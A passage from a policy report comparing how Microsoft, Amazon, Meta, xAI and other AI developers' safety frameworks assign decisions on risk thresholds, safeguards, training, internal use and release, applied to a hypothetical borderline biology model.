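| Internal deployment | Nobody named |
| Release | Executive Officers or delegates |
| Change to the framework | Nobody named (the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews it) |

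### Training and other developers' models at Microsoft

Microsoft's framework covers training as well as deployment. Tests during pre-training are meant to allow a pause if a model's abilities jump. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. This is a firmer commitment than Anthropic's current policy contains, but the framework does not name anyone to order or end the pause. The Executive Officers have authority only over the recommendation on deployment. The framework does not say whether "deployment" includes use by Microsoft's own staff.

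Many of the models Microsoft sells come from other developers, including OpenAI. The framework applies to such a model only if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes it, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original figure is unknown, Microsoft assumes 10^25 operations, so the cut-off is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Third-party models that Microsoft hosts unchanged or adjusts lightly fall under its broader AI governance programme instead, and the Executive Officers do not have to approve them under this framework.

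In October 2023, Microsoft told the British government that it ran a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review OpenAI's frontier models before release, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. Microsoft's current framework does not mention the board, so the 2023 account does not establish who decides now.

Microsoft has more of its own models to assess than it did then. In June, Suleyman (2026) announced seven from its Microsoft AI division in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. Microsoft promises to publish the relevant evaluations and the risk classification for each model the framework covers, subject to security and commercial limits. It does not promise to disclose who approved the release, or whether that person was an officer or a delegate.

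### Amazon: three officers and "senior leadership"

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 and has apparently not updated it since. The company promised to revisit the document at least once a year but did not commit to changing it. The framework predates SB 53, so a separate document may cover Amazon's compliance with that law.

Amazon has one "Critical Capability Threshold" for each of three risks. A model crosses the first if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a CBRN weapon. It crosses the second if it would enable a moderately skilled attacker to discover and exploit valuable security holes, and the third if it could fully automate AI research that leads to severely dangerous models.

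If an evaluation result exceeds a threshold, the team that ran the evaluation must report this to Amazon's senior leadership. The report goes to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the plan for safeguards and the evidence that they work, and must "approve the mitigations prior to deployment". It also reviews a later evaluation of the safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision".

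The company therefore cannot deploy the model without senior leadership's agreement. It is less clear whether any particular one of the three officers has to agree. They are probably the senior leadership for this purpose, since the framework names them straight after requiring a report to that group. But they may be only the first recipients, with a wider or higher group making the decision. Even if the three officers do decide, the framework has no voting rule, so an outsider cannot safely conclude that the Chief Security Officer has a veto.

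Who has the final say matters because the three have different interests. The senior vice president oversees the team that built the model and presumably wants it released. The Chief Security Officer has less reason to favour a launch, and a lawyer would normally advise on the decision without making it. If the senior vice president can approve the safeguards over the security officer's objection, the arrangement offers much less protection than the list of recipients suggests.

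The framework does not specify who makes the final go/no-go decision. It requires senior leadership to review the safeguards evaluation during that decision and gives nobody else a comparable role, so senior leadership is the most likely decision-maker.

| Decision at Amazon | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Threshold reached | Nobody named (the evaluation team reports a model that exceeds one) |
| Safeguards adequate | Senior leadership, if the model has crossed a threshold |
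| Residual risk acceptable | Nobody named; probably senior leadership, in the go/no-go decision |
| Training continues | Nobody named |
| Internal deployment | Nobody named |
| Release | Probably senior leadership, if the model has crossed a threshold; otherwise nobody named |
| Change to the framework | Nobody named |

The board is graded "not mentioned" on every row. Amazon places the framework within a company-wide responsible AI programme, which is supposed to make compliance visible across the business, but the framework does not connect that programme to the board.

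### How far down Amazon's decision can travel

Amazon's governance section has no equivalent of Microsoft's "(or their delegates)", and the word "senior" sets a rough minimum rank. If a middle manager approved the safeguards for a model above a threshold, Amazon would struggle to describe that as approval by senior leadership, whereas Microsoft's framework expressly allows it. Amazon's wording is stronger on this point, though Microsoft's describes the final decision more clearly.

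Amazon's minimum rank applies only to models above a threshold. Amazon reviews the evaluation results for other frontier models "during launch processes", and the framework does not identify the reviewer. The evaluation team's finding therefore determines whether senior executives have to consider the model.

Amazon tests models during training as well as before deployment, but it promises only to withhold a dangerous model from public release. Its framework does not commit the company to stop training such a model or require approval for internal use. Amazon's researchers could therefore keep using a model that had crossed the threshold for automated AI research while senior leadership considered the safeguards for its release.

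### What the Nova evaluations show about approval

Amazon has published two detailed applications of its framework, both to models in its Nova family. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) from Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team found the model "safe for public release". They name the outside organisations that examined the evidence, but no executive who approved the release.

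The evidence on biology was less reassuring than that conclusion. Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, put 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems to Nova Premier. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, for crossing the biological threshold. Someone at Amazon then had to accept that the model could be released because this ability alone was not sufficient.

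The second evaluation involved an even closer judgement. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) describes a Nemesys study with nearly 800 participants, which found that the model gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Nemesys still placed the model below the overall CBRN threshold, and Amazon responded with stronger filters and extra monitoring for radiological topics.

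Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so a model could cross it by giving enough help with a radiological weapon alone. The finding must mean that the model's help would not let a non-expert reliably build and use one. That is plausible, but it is a judgement of degree. Because it placed the model below the threshold, the framework did not require senior leadership to approve the new filters or decide whether they were adequate, and the paper does not record who made those decisions.

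A looser description of a threshold can have the same effect. The paper at one point defines the cyber threshold as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable vulnerabilities, while the framework refers to a moderately skilled attacker. A model that helped only people with some training would fall below the paper's threshold but above the framework's. Krishna and colleagues use the framework's version in their conclusion, so the slip probably did not change the result.

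Both papers also report that external reviewers agreed the models were safe for public release. METR's own statement on Nova 2.0 Lite concludes only that the model does not cross the threshold for automated AI research, and it relies mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. METR did not test the model for weapons or cyber risks for that statement, and it had no vote on the launch. The Nova Premier paper says Amazon sought the assessors' "final assessment", which readers could mistake for a final decision.

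METR also asked about internal use, and Amazon gave it information that put an upper limit on the time between the model's first internal use and its public release. The framework does not require anyone to approve internal use, but METR evidently considered the delay relevant to the risk.

The papers do not record the decisions. The *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* service card, a public document from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, covers the release that was current on 2 December 2025, eight weeks before the full evaluation appeared. Amazon's staff may have finished the tests well before the launch, but the paper does not show what the people who approved the launch had read.

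Amazon judged both models to be below every threshold, so neither case tested the rule that senior leadership must approve the safeguards. The cases show that Amazon carried out the evaluations it promised, but not how its executives would handle a model that failed one.

### Hosted models and published weights at Amazon

Amazon's framework covers "frontier models developed by Amazon", but not other developers' models that Amazon offers through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD, Amazon describes applying its safety framework to the Nova family.

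*Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, describes the release of one such model. The model, from Anthropic, hands requests that trigger the guardrails to the older Opus 4.8. Herzog's job is different from that of the Chief Security Officer in Amazon's framework, though the titles are similar. Anthropic approves its hosted models under its own policy, and any further check by Amazon is not part of Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework.

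On 1 December 2026, Amazon announced that anyone could download the weights of its newest model, Ergo (*Introducing Amazon Ergo*, 2026). Amazon developed Ergo itself and calls it a frontier model, so the framework's promise to evaluate models before deployment should apply. But the framework has no separate approval for publishing weights. If Ergo was below every threshold, the decision to publish its weights did not have to go to senior leadership, even though it is hard to undo.

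Amazon responded to the radiological finding for Nova 2.0 Lite with filters and monitoring that it controls. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave out such filters, and Amazon cannot monitor their use. Approving an open release therefore means accepting the model's risk without those protections, and Amazon's framework does not assign that decision to anyone in particular.

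## Meta and xAI: how their frameworks assign the decision

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer makes the final decision on releasing a model, although one passage in its safety framework also lets a subordinate, the Director of Alignment and Risk, approve the release. xAI develops the Grok models and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. It does not say who makes any of the seven decisions. Its "risk owners" are responsible for reducing risks and watching for incidents, but they have no stated power to block a release.

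Meta's board has general oversight of compliance. xAI's framework mentions neither a board nor a chief executive.

### Meta's two named officers

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, appears to be the latest. It replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, in which Meta (2025) had "a leadership team" decide on release and "senior-level decision-makers" make the final assessment of how much a model would help an attacker, but defined neither group. In Version 2, Meta still promises to involve "senior decision-makers", also undefined, throughout a model's life, but it gives the main decisions to the two officers.

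Meta's framework identifies the decision-makers only by title. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, appointed Alexandr Wang as the company's first Chief AI Officer in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Wang had run Scale AI, which labels training data. The framework gives no role to Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes.

### From threat scenarios to a risk threshold

Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as low-skilled people obtaining known biological weapons. Its staff, with outside experts where appropriate, develop threat scenarios that describe how a model could help bring about each outcome. They then test the model, usually in a version without safeguards, to see whether it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario.

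A few of the tests have fixed limits. In cybersecurity, testers first give the model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If its success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" risk and will not deploy it as planned until it has finished harder tests. No executive has to decide to hold the model back at that stage.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director then assign one of three thresholds: moderate or lower, high, or critical. Both presumably have to agree, since the framework uses the word "and", but it has no rule for resolving a disagreement. Anthropic also relies on two officers, though its policy does not specify whether one reports to the other. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, so a Director who insisted on a higher threshold would be opposing their own boss.

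Competitors' models affect this finding less under Version 2 than under the 2025 framework. The 2025 framework counted an outcome only if nobody could already achieve it with existing tools. Under Version 2, the test is whether anyone could achieve it without general-purpose AI, so a rival's dangerous model no longer removes an outcome from the list. But Meta may still use studies comparing people who use its model with people who use existing AI models, and a small difference could support a lower threshold.

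### Who approves a Meta release

Once the safeguards are in place, Meta assesses the residual risk. The relevant research or product teams review the assessment, along with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed". Meta may deploy a model at the high or critical threshold only if the safeguards have reduced its risk to moderate or lower, a limit much like Microsoft's.

The framework describes the next step in two ways. Under section 2.1.3, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director decides whether to ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. Under section 2.3, the Director is responsible for carrying out the process, and deployment takes place "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer".

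The better reading is that a release always needs the Chief AI Officer's approval, because section 2.1.3 refers to section 2.3 for more information, which makes the Director subordinate to the Chief AI Officer. The word "or" would then mainly let the Director send a model back for more work without consulting anyone. But section 2.1.3 also lists approval among the things either officer may do, so Meta could defend a release that only the Director had approved.

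Under either reading, the Director cannot veto a release that the Chief AI Officer approves. The Director has more formal power earlier, when the two assign the threshold together.

Meta also requires a risk review before every launch across the company to check that the safeguards are in place. The framework does not specify who conducts this review or whether they can refuse a launch. If they can, a release also needs their approval.

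Unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, Meta does not expressly allow its decision-maker to delegate. This makes it fairly clear how senior the person deciding must be, but it concentrates a lot of authority in one job. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole system of evaluations and safeguards, controls the Director's resources and approves the result. The officer presumably also wants Meta's models to succeed commercially.

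Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report suspected violations of the framework confidentially or anonymously. Every report will go to the two officers and to Meta's internal governance function, which monitors compliance. The Chief AI Officer would therefore receive any complaint that they had wrongly approved a model. At Anthropic, by contrast, a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach at least one director.

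### Whether Meta would stop development

Meta's framework covers both development and deployment. A model is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. It is also critical if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario (the model would be essential to it) and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned form of deployment.

Version 2 changed the label for the critical threshold from "Stop development", used in 2025, to "Develop with Mitigations". The rule itself changed less than the label. The old rule already let development resume once Meta had identified adequate safeguards, whereas the new one requires Meta to have implemented and validated them. Meta also acknowledges in version 2 that the strict access controls a critical model needs are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", so in practice work on the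 model would have to stop until the safeguards were ready.

Version 2 also removed a way around the old rule. Previously, if a model appeared to enable a threat scenario, Meta would look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it could add new scenarios to the framework and test the model against them, which might move the model down to the high threshold.

The framework doesn't state who orders the halt or ends it. The two officers start the process by assigning the critical threshold, but the clause on approving models applies only to deployment. The standard for resuming work is also inconsistent. The table of thresholds allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the accompanying text requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The Chief AI Officer, as head of the process, would probably make the decision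 and could cite the looser wording.

The definition of "critical" also gives the officers some discretion. Under its second part, a model that could uniquely enable an attack is critical only if Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Officers who are optimistic about the safeguards, or who plan a more restricted release, could assign the "high" threshold instead and avoid the rule on development.

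### Publishing a model's weights

Meta has published the weights of many of its models, a step it cannot undo. In 2025, the company wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly. Version 2 of its framework still lists the benefits of sharing weights but doesn't repeat that intention.

Meta's framework treats an "open release" as one form of deployment among several, so it needs only the Chief AI Officer's approval, as a closed release does. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) confirms that the same standards apply to open and closed models.

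The tests do differ, because testers assume an attacker can only send requests to a model that stays on Meta's servers but can retrain one that is openly released. For an open release, they therefore train the model on dangerous subjects themselves to estimate the most an attacker could do with it. The safeguards must also withstand similar retraining, so a model at the high threshold might easily pass the tests for a closed product but fail those for an open release.

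That approach is sensible for an irreversible decision if the tests are good. But if the tests miss something, the framework's later protections do little. Meta promises to update its published safety report after a major incident, and it may re-evaluate safeguards periodically, but neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded. Requiring a second approval for open releases, from the board or someone outside the Chief AI Officer's chain of command, would add a check before the model is released.

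Under Meta's framework, a change such as publishing the weights of a model first offered as a closed product may require an updated report. The later release is also a new deployment, so it should need the Chief AI Officer's approval again.

### The decision on Muse Spark 1.1

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company's first report on a model under the new framework, found the residual risks of using Muse Spark in the Meta AI assistant acceptable. Before adding safeguards to the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) could not rule out that the model had reached the high threshold for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks. In its report of 9 July, the company concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area, "and we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1".

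Meta's report covers a model treated as high risk, whereas Amazon's published evaluations covered models that Amazon judged to be below every threshold. Someone at Meta therefore had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The framework formally gave that decision to the Chief AI Officer, but the company's conclusion refers only to "we". The report's listed authors are Meta's AI security team and a preparedness and alignment team from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which brings together the company's AI work. These teams wrote up the evidence but did not necessarily approve the release.

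Meta's framework requires these reports to give the reasons for a deployment decision and to describe the internal processes that "recommended the model for deployment". It does not require them to name the person who accepted the recommendation.

### Meta's board and changes to its framework

According to Meta's framework, the company's directors provide "oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance". The framework doesn't require anyone to tell them about a particular model, and it doesn't give them the power to stop one. Their grade is therefore "informed afterwards" for all seven decisions.

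The Director and the Chief AI Officer also control the framework itself. Meta must update it at least every twelve months, and the two officers confirm each new version before publication. Meta must publish its reasons for a change, but the officers who apply the thresholds can also change them without asking the board. At Anthropic, the equivalent change needs the board's approval.

| Decision at Meta | Who decides |
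|---|---|
| Threshold reached | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Safeguards adequate | Chief AI Officer, in approving deployment (or the Director, under section 2.1.3) |
| Residual risk acceptable | Chief AI Officer, in approving deployment (or the Director, under section 2.1.3) |
| Training continues | Nobody named; probably the Chief AI Officer |
| Internal deployment | Chief AI Officer, if the approval rule covers internal use |
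| Release | Chief AI Officer (or the Director, under section 2.1.3) |
| Change to the framework | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |

The entry for internal deployment is uncertain because Meta defines "deployment" to include use by its own staff but adds that some requirements do not apply to every type of deployment. The table also leaves out the earlier question of whether the framework covers a model at all. The framework covers a model if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, or if it is "reasonably likely" to be more capable in a dangerous area than existing models. The second test requires judgement, and Meta does not specify who applies it.

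### xAI's rule has no decision-maker

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised an updated version within three months. The final Risk Management Framework, from xAI (2025), followed in August. In December, xAI (2025) renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and stated that it complied with California's SB 53. The latest version that can be identified took effect on 30 June 2026.

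In that version, xAI (2026) adopts a fairly strict rule. The company will develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The rule covers training as well as release and requires a margin of safety, but it doesn't specify who determines whether the risks are acceptable. The framework also refers to "the final decision", which reflects an overall judgement of the evidence, without identifying who makes it.

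Under xAI's framework, an engineer, a committee or the chief executive could make the determination. The two-sentence governance section refers to internal structures, risk management across a model's life, and legal and compliance reviews, but includes no names, titles or reporting lines. Google's framework is also vague, but it requires some kind of governance body to accept the risk.

xAI's framework has the same gap for all seven decisions. It doesn't assign responsibility for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, judging the safeguards or changing the framework. It has no separate rule for publishing a model's weights, although xAI says its safeguards take account of how it distributes a model. The board's grade is "not mentioned" for all seven decisions.

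xAI does not appear to have filled the gap with a public statement elsewhere. In the absence of a rule, authority over releases follows the ordinary chain of command, which leads to Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX. He is the most likely final decision-maker, but that conclusion comes from his position and not from the framework.

### What a risk owner does

xAI's framework gives responsibility to only one group of people, its risk owners. In business, a risk owner is usually the person accountable for controlling a particular risk. At xAI, risk owners are responsible for "proactively mitigating identified risks" and for monitoring serious incidents and imminent threats. They may learn of these from internal tests, automated alerts, employees, users or public posts on X, the social network owned by the same group.

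A risk owner for biological weapons might therefore commission a better filter or investigate a suspicious pattern of use. If the filter failed its tests a day before a launch, the risk owner could presumably object. But the framework does not require the company to seek the risk owner's agreement or wait for it. It also does not specify who appoints risk owners, how senior they are or whom they report to.

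The risk owners' role grew and then shrank. In August 2025, they only had to mitigate risks. The December version added monitoring for incidents and periodic audits "to enforce framework implementation", which was the closest they came to having authority over other staff. Even then, they would have been auditing work they were partly responsible for. The June 2026 version dropped the audits and moved risk owners from the section on governance to the one on incident reporting, which suggests that xAI sees them mainly as people who respond to problems.

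The framework also does not explicitly give risk owners the power to shut down a dangerous system. Under the framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if leaving it running would unjustifiably increase a risk. This wording does not require the company to act or specify who would give the order.

The June version also omits xAI's 2025 promise that employees could anonymously report failures to follow the framework and would be protected from retaliation. It lists "employee escalation" only as one of the ways the company may learn of an incident.

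### If a Grok model exceeds a benchmark limit

The two 2025 versions of xAI's framework set numerical conditions for deployment, which was unusual among these seven developers. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its beliefs under pressure to lie.

Fixed limits can make the decision-maker less important, because anyone with the results can see whether a model has passed. But xAI also wrote that the benefits of a particular release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might give to trusted defenders. The exception could be reasonable in that case, but the clause also applied to other releases, and the framework did not specify who could use it to release a model that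 had failed a test.

The June 2026 version contains neither the numbers nor the exception. It refers to "risk tiers" for each type of risk but does not define them. If a model's risk is unacceptable, xAI may limit who can use it, add controls or repeat the assessment, and it must not proceed until the risk is acceptable. The new rule is stricter as written but harder to check, because outsiders no longer know what result would count as a failure. Whoever makes the determination can also decide what counts as a failure.

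### What the SpaceX merger changed

SpaceX acquired xAI's parent company, X.AI Holdings, on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned public share sale. In May, Musk announced that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). This might mean that SpaceX itself would take over responsibility for the framework.

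The later documents indicate otherwise. The framework that took effect at the end of June commits "xAI LLC", a limited liability company. The business adopted the name SpaceXAI a week later (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). In October it became SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, dated 12 October 2026, list the contracting party as SpaceXAI LLC, a Nevada company.

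SpaceXAI LLC is probably xAI LLC under a new name, though the terms do not confirm it. If so, a subsidiary is still responsible for the framework, and "dissolved" meant that xAI had ceased to be a separate business. SpaceX also treated xAI as a subsidiary in May, when it warned investors that the unit faced regulatory risk under the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws on frontier AI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Anyone citing the framework against the company should still confirm which legal entity it binds.

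Since the merger, the directors with the highest authority have been those of SpaceX, who also supervise a rocket and satellite business. A limited liability company need not have its own board, so there may be no directors below them responsible for AI alone. Musk is SpaceX's chairman and chief executive and can elect most of its directors, so the board is not well placed to overrule him on a release.

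None of this changed the directors' role under the framework, because they had no role in the two versions before the merger or in the one after it. SpaceX's board could create a committee to review new Grok models, or require its own approval for the most dangerous ones.

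## One borderline model under all seven frameworks

Suppose a developer is midway through training a new model. The model passes three of five tests of whether it could help someone with an undergraduate science education make a known biological weapon, and the company's experts disagree about whether it has reached the capability threshold. In trials, the safeguards stop most but not all attempts to extract weapons advice. A competitor already sells a model with similar abilities, and the product team wants to launch in four weeks.

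To keep the comparison fair, we assume that the model has no other worrying ability, that it is large enough for every framework to cover it, and that the company will run it on its own servers without publishing the weights. We also assume that outsiders don't know how good the competitor's safeguards are. An approval counts as required only if the framework doesn't let the company go ahead without it, so a power to step in and stop something does not count. In the tables, a dagger (†) marks each entry that rests on interpretation.

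### Who settles the experts' disagreement

Most of the later approvals depend on someone finding that the model has reached a threshold. Only OpenAI and Meta clearly say who makes that finding for a model still in training. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes it, unless the chief executive overrides the group. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the threshold together. Amazon's evaluation team must report any result that exceeds a threshold, so in practice the team makes the finding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI do not say who makes it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the finding when they approve a Risk Report, but those reports do not cover a model that is still in training and not in use.

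The companies also treat unresolved doubt differently. OpenAI and Meta have both treated models as having crossed a threshold because they could not rule it out. Meta designs its tests "to validate the absence of risk" and follows a strong result with harder tests, so after three passes out of five it would test the model further before it could call the model safe.

By contrast, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* applies extra requirements if evaluations "demonstrate" that a model meets or exceeds a threshold. An evaluation team could reasonably conclude that three passes and a divided panel do not demonstrate this, in which case the framework would not require senior leadership to consider the model's safeguards.

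The disagreement matters less under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), because that framework also has a lower, "tracked" level for these weapons. Experts who disagree about the critical level might well agree that the model has reached the tracked one. A public release would then need the governance function's approval whether or not the model had reached the critical level, and reaching it would only add the need for a safety case. If the result reached an alert threshold but staff judged the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, Google's response plan could consist only of moving the alert threshold.

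At Microsoft, the rating depends on whom the model helps and how much. A model that gives some assistance to an expert with a PhD, working on a known threat, is a medium risk. If it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a general science education, the risk is high, and if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person, the risk is critical. Specialists' technical judgment about whether three passes amount to some assistance or meaningful uplift could therefore determine whether any executive has to approve the model.

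### Continuing to train the model

If Meta's officers did not assign the critical threshold, five of the seven frameworks would let training continue without anyone's approval. Training is already under way, so it continues if nobody raises the matter.

OpenAI classes helping a novice make a known weapon as a High capability, and only a Critical capability would put conditions on development. The chief executive could stop the run but would not have to approve continuing it. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would let any of several senior leaders veto a reinforcement learning run, but they review it before it starts. If the test results arrived halfway through, the leaders might already have approved the run on weaker evidence.

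Under Google's rules, the only condition on further training is security. Staff can meet it by applying the recommended protection, which is designed to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups from stealing the weights. Google can also judge that weaker security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The competitor's practices could therefore affect this decision a month before launch, and Google DeepMind doesn't identify who makes it.

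At Meta, the outcome depends on which threshold the two officers assign. The high threshold puts conditions on deployment only, while the critical threshold stops development until safeguards are in place. For biology, Meta defines a critical model partly as one that could contribute to an attack "even before full model deployment", including through stolen weights or internal use. A model that can guide a novice would also be useful to someone who stole it, so the Director could use the same three tests to argue for "critical". If the Chief AI Officer disagreed, no rule would settle the disagreement, and training would presumably continue in the meantime.

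Microsoft promises to pause development if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. In this case the safeguards are imperfect but may still improve, so the engineers could fairly say that they had not yet failed. Microsoft's framework does not say who decides when they have failed. Amazon's framework requires no approval to continue training.

Anthropic's commitments to delay development depend on its threshold for automated AI research, so a biology result cannot trigger them. The RSO must approve "relevant" development decisions, and continuing development after a result like this is arguably one of them. But a company can continue training without consciously deciding to, which would leave the RSO with nothing to approve.

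xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has the strictest rule, allowing both development and release only if the risks are found to be acceptable. Taken literally, the rule means that training should stop until somebody makes that finding, but the framework does not name anyone to make it or to order the stop. It also commits xAI to a full assessment only once a year. The company "may" run smaller evaluations in between, for example if it has reason to believe its basis for accepting the risks has materially changed.

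### Letting staff use the model

Staff would probably start using the model well before the four weeks were up, if only to try out the product. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would not require anyone to approve this internal use.

Google DeepMind deliberately exempts internal use at its biological thresholds. Its stricter rule for high-risk internal uses does not apply either, because this model has not reached the AI research or stealth thresholds. A team could therefore use the model without going to the governance function, even to build internal security infrastructure, which Google gives as an example of a high-risk use.

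The result is the same at Microsoft and Amazon, whose frameworks don't address the matter. A manager at either company could presumably let a team start using the model.

Biological risk does not trigger Anthropic's duty to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model. Staff use would still need the RSO's approval if it counted as a relevant deployment decision.

If the model were an agent that represented a substantial increase in capability, OpenAI's chief executive or a designee would make the decision. For any other model, the main protection is the review that OpenAI now requires before a model moves from research to internal use. OpenAI has not said who gives final approval in that review. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI developers, recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad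 internal use. The review described in November at least partly meets that recommendation.

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer's approval appears necessary, though the framework leaves some doubt about internal use. For biological risk, Meta promises not to deploy a high-risk model "externally" without strong additional evidence that the safeguards work, so employees could be using the model while testers were still repairing the safeguards. Meta does commit to regularly assessing the catastrophic risks of internal use and to giving the authorities a summary "as appropriate".

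xAI applies the same rule to use as to training. Somebody must find the risks acceptable first, assuming that "use" includes use by the company's own staff. If nobody does, staff should not have access, but the framework gives no one the task of withholding it.

### Releasing the model to the public

Release is the only one of the three moments when every framework could require approval. It is also when the imperfect safeguards and the competitor's model matter most.

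At OpenAI, the SAG would recommend for or against release, and the chief executive or a designee would decide. The competitor's model would be little help to the product team, because OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival lacks comparable protection, and nobody in this case can do that. The chief executive would therefore have to judge OpenAI's own safeguards on their merits. The chief executive's approval would be enough unless the board or its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) intervened.

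Google could use the competitor argument on weaker evidence, because its framework sets no standard of proof for it. The governance function would then have to accept the risk, and the Launch Review forum would have to approve the launch, though the two may be the same body. Google could not release the model unless the governance function had considered it.

Meta is unusually specific about how well safeguards must work. Its example is BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests that could support biological weapons development. The model must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of attacks. Safeguards that stop most attacks could easily pass. But Meta also promises to "ensure consistent refusal" against the most advanced known attacks, and in this case the testers have found some that succeed. The Chief AI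 Officer would have to decide whether passing the benchmark was enough. The Director could ask for more safeguards but could not veto the release.

Microsoft's Executive Officers, or their delegates, could approve the model only if its risk rating fell to low or medium with the safeguards in place. The unnamed people who give the rating would have to decide whether the remaining successful attacks were serious enough to keep it at high. If they gave a medium rating from the start because of the competitor's model, the release might not need an executive's approval.

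If Amazon's evaluation team reported a result above the threshold, senior leadership would have to approve the safeguards. Otherwise, someone the framework doesn't identify would review the results during the ordinary launch process. At xAI, someone would have to find the risk acceptable. That person could also restrict the model's full abilities to trusted partners or government agencies, which the company's framework allows.

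Anthropic's process could be the longest. The launch would probably fall between Risk Reports, so the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to approve it, most likely together with the chief executive. The product team's best argument would be that a similar model is already on sale. If that argument played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would also have to approve, assuming a cautious reading in which this exception applies between reports. Anthropic would have four weeks to draft a Risk Report, collect internal feedback and obtain four approvals, and the launch would be blocked if either the board or the trust did not respond.

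An external review would probably not finish before the launch in 28 days, because Anthropic's timetable allows up to 37 days after the report goes to the board and the trustees. The two officers would have an obvious reason to base their case on the safeguards and mention the competitor only briefly, and doing so would leave the decision with them.

### The seven arrangements compared

The table covers the public release of this model. The dates are those of the framework versions described in the company sections, so a reader with a newer version should recheck the row.

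| Company | Final decision-maker | Required approvals | Advisers | Board involvement | Who may change the framework | Version date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and RSO† | Both officers†; also the board and LTBT if the competitor's model plays a major role† | Internal experts and reviewers for a Risk Report; nobody named between reports | Informed afterwards†, or must approve if the competitor's model plays a major role† | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO, after consulting the LTBT | 8 July 2026 |
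| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | SAG | Foundation board able to reverse†; SSC able to halt | Chief executive or designee, on the SAG's recommendation† | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum† | Governance function and Launch Review forum, which may be the same body† | Nobody named; probably the internal safety councils† | Not mentioned | Nobody named | 17 April 2026 |
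| Microsoft | Executive Officers or delegates | Executive Officers or delegates, if the model's first rating is high or critical† | Unnamed author of the recommendation | Informed afterwards† | Nobody named; the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Senior leadership† | Senior leadership, if the model has crossed the threshold† | Evaluation team† | Not mentioned | Nobody named | February 2025 |
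| Meta | Chief AI Officer† | Chief AI Officer, or possibly the Director alone† | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Informed afterwards† | Chief AI Officer and Director | 7 April 2026 |
| xAI | Nobody named; probably Elon Musk† | One finding that the risk is acceptable, by nobody named† | Nobody named | Not mentioned | Nobody named | 30 June 2026 |

OpenAI's rules for frontier models are the oldest in the table after Amazon's, and the company has announced that it is rewriting them.

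### Counting the approvals

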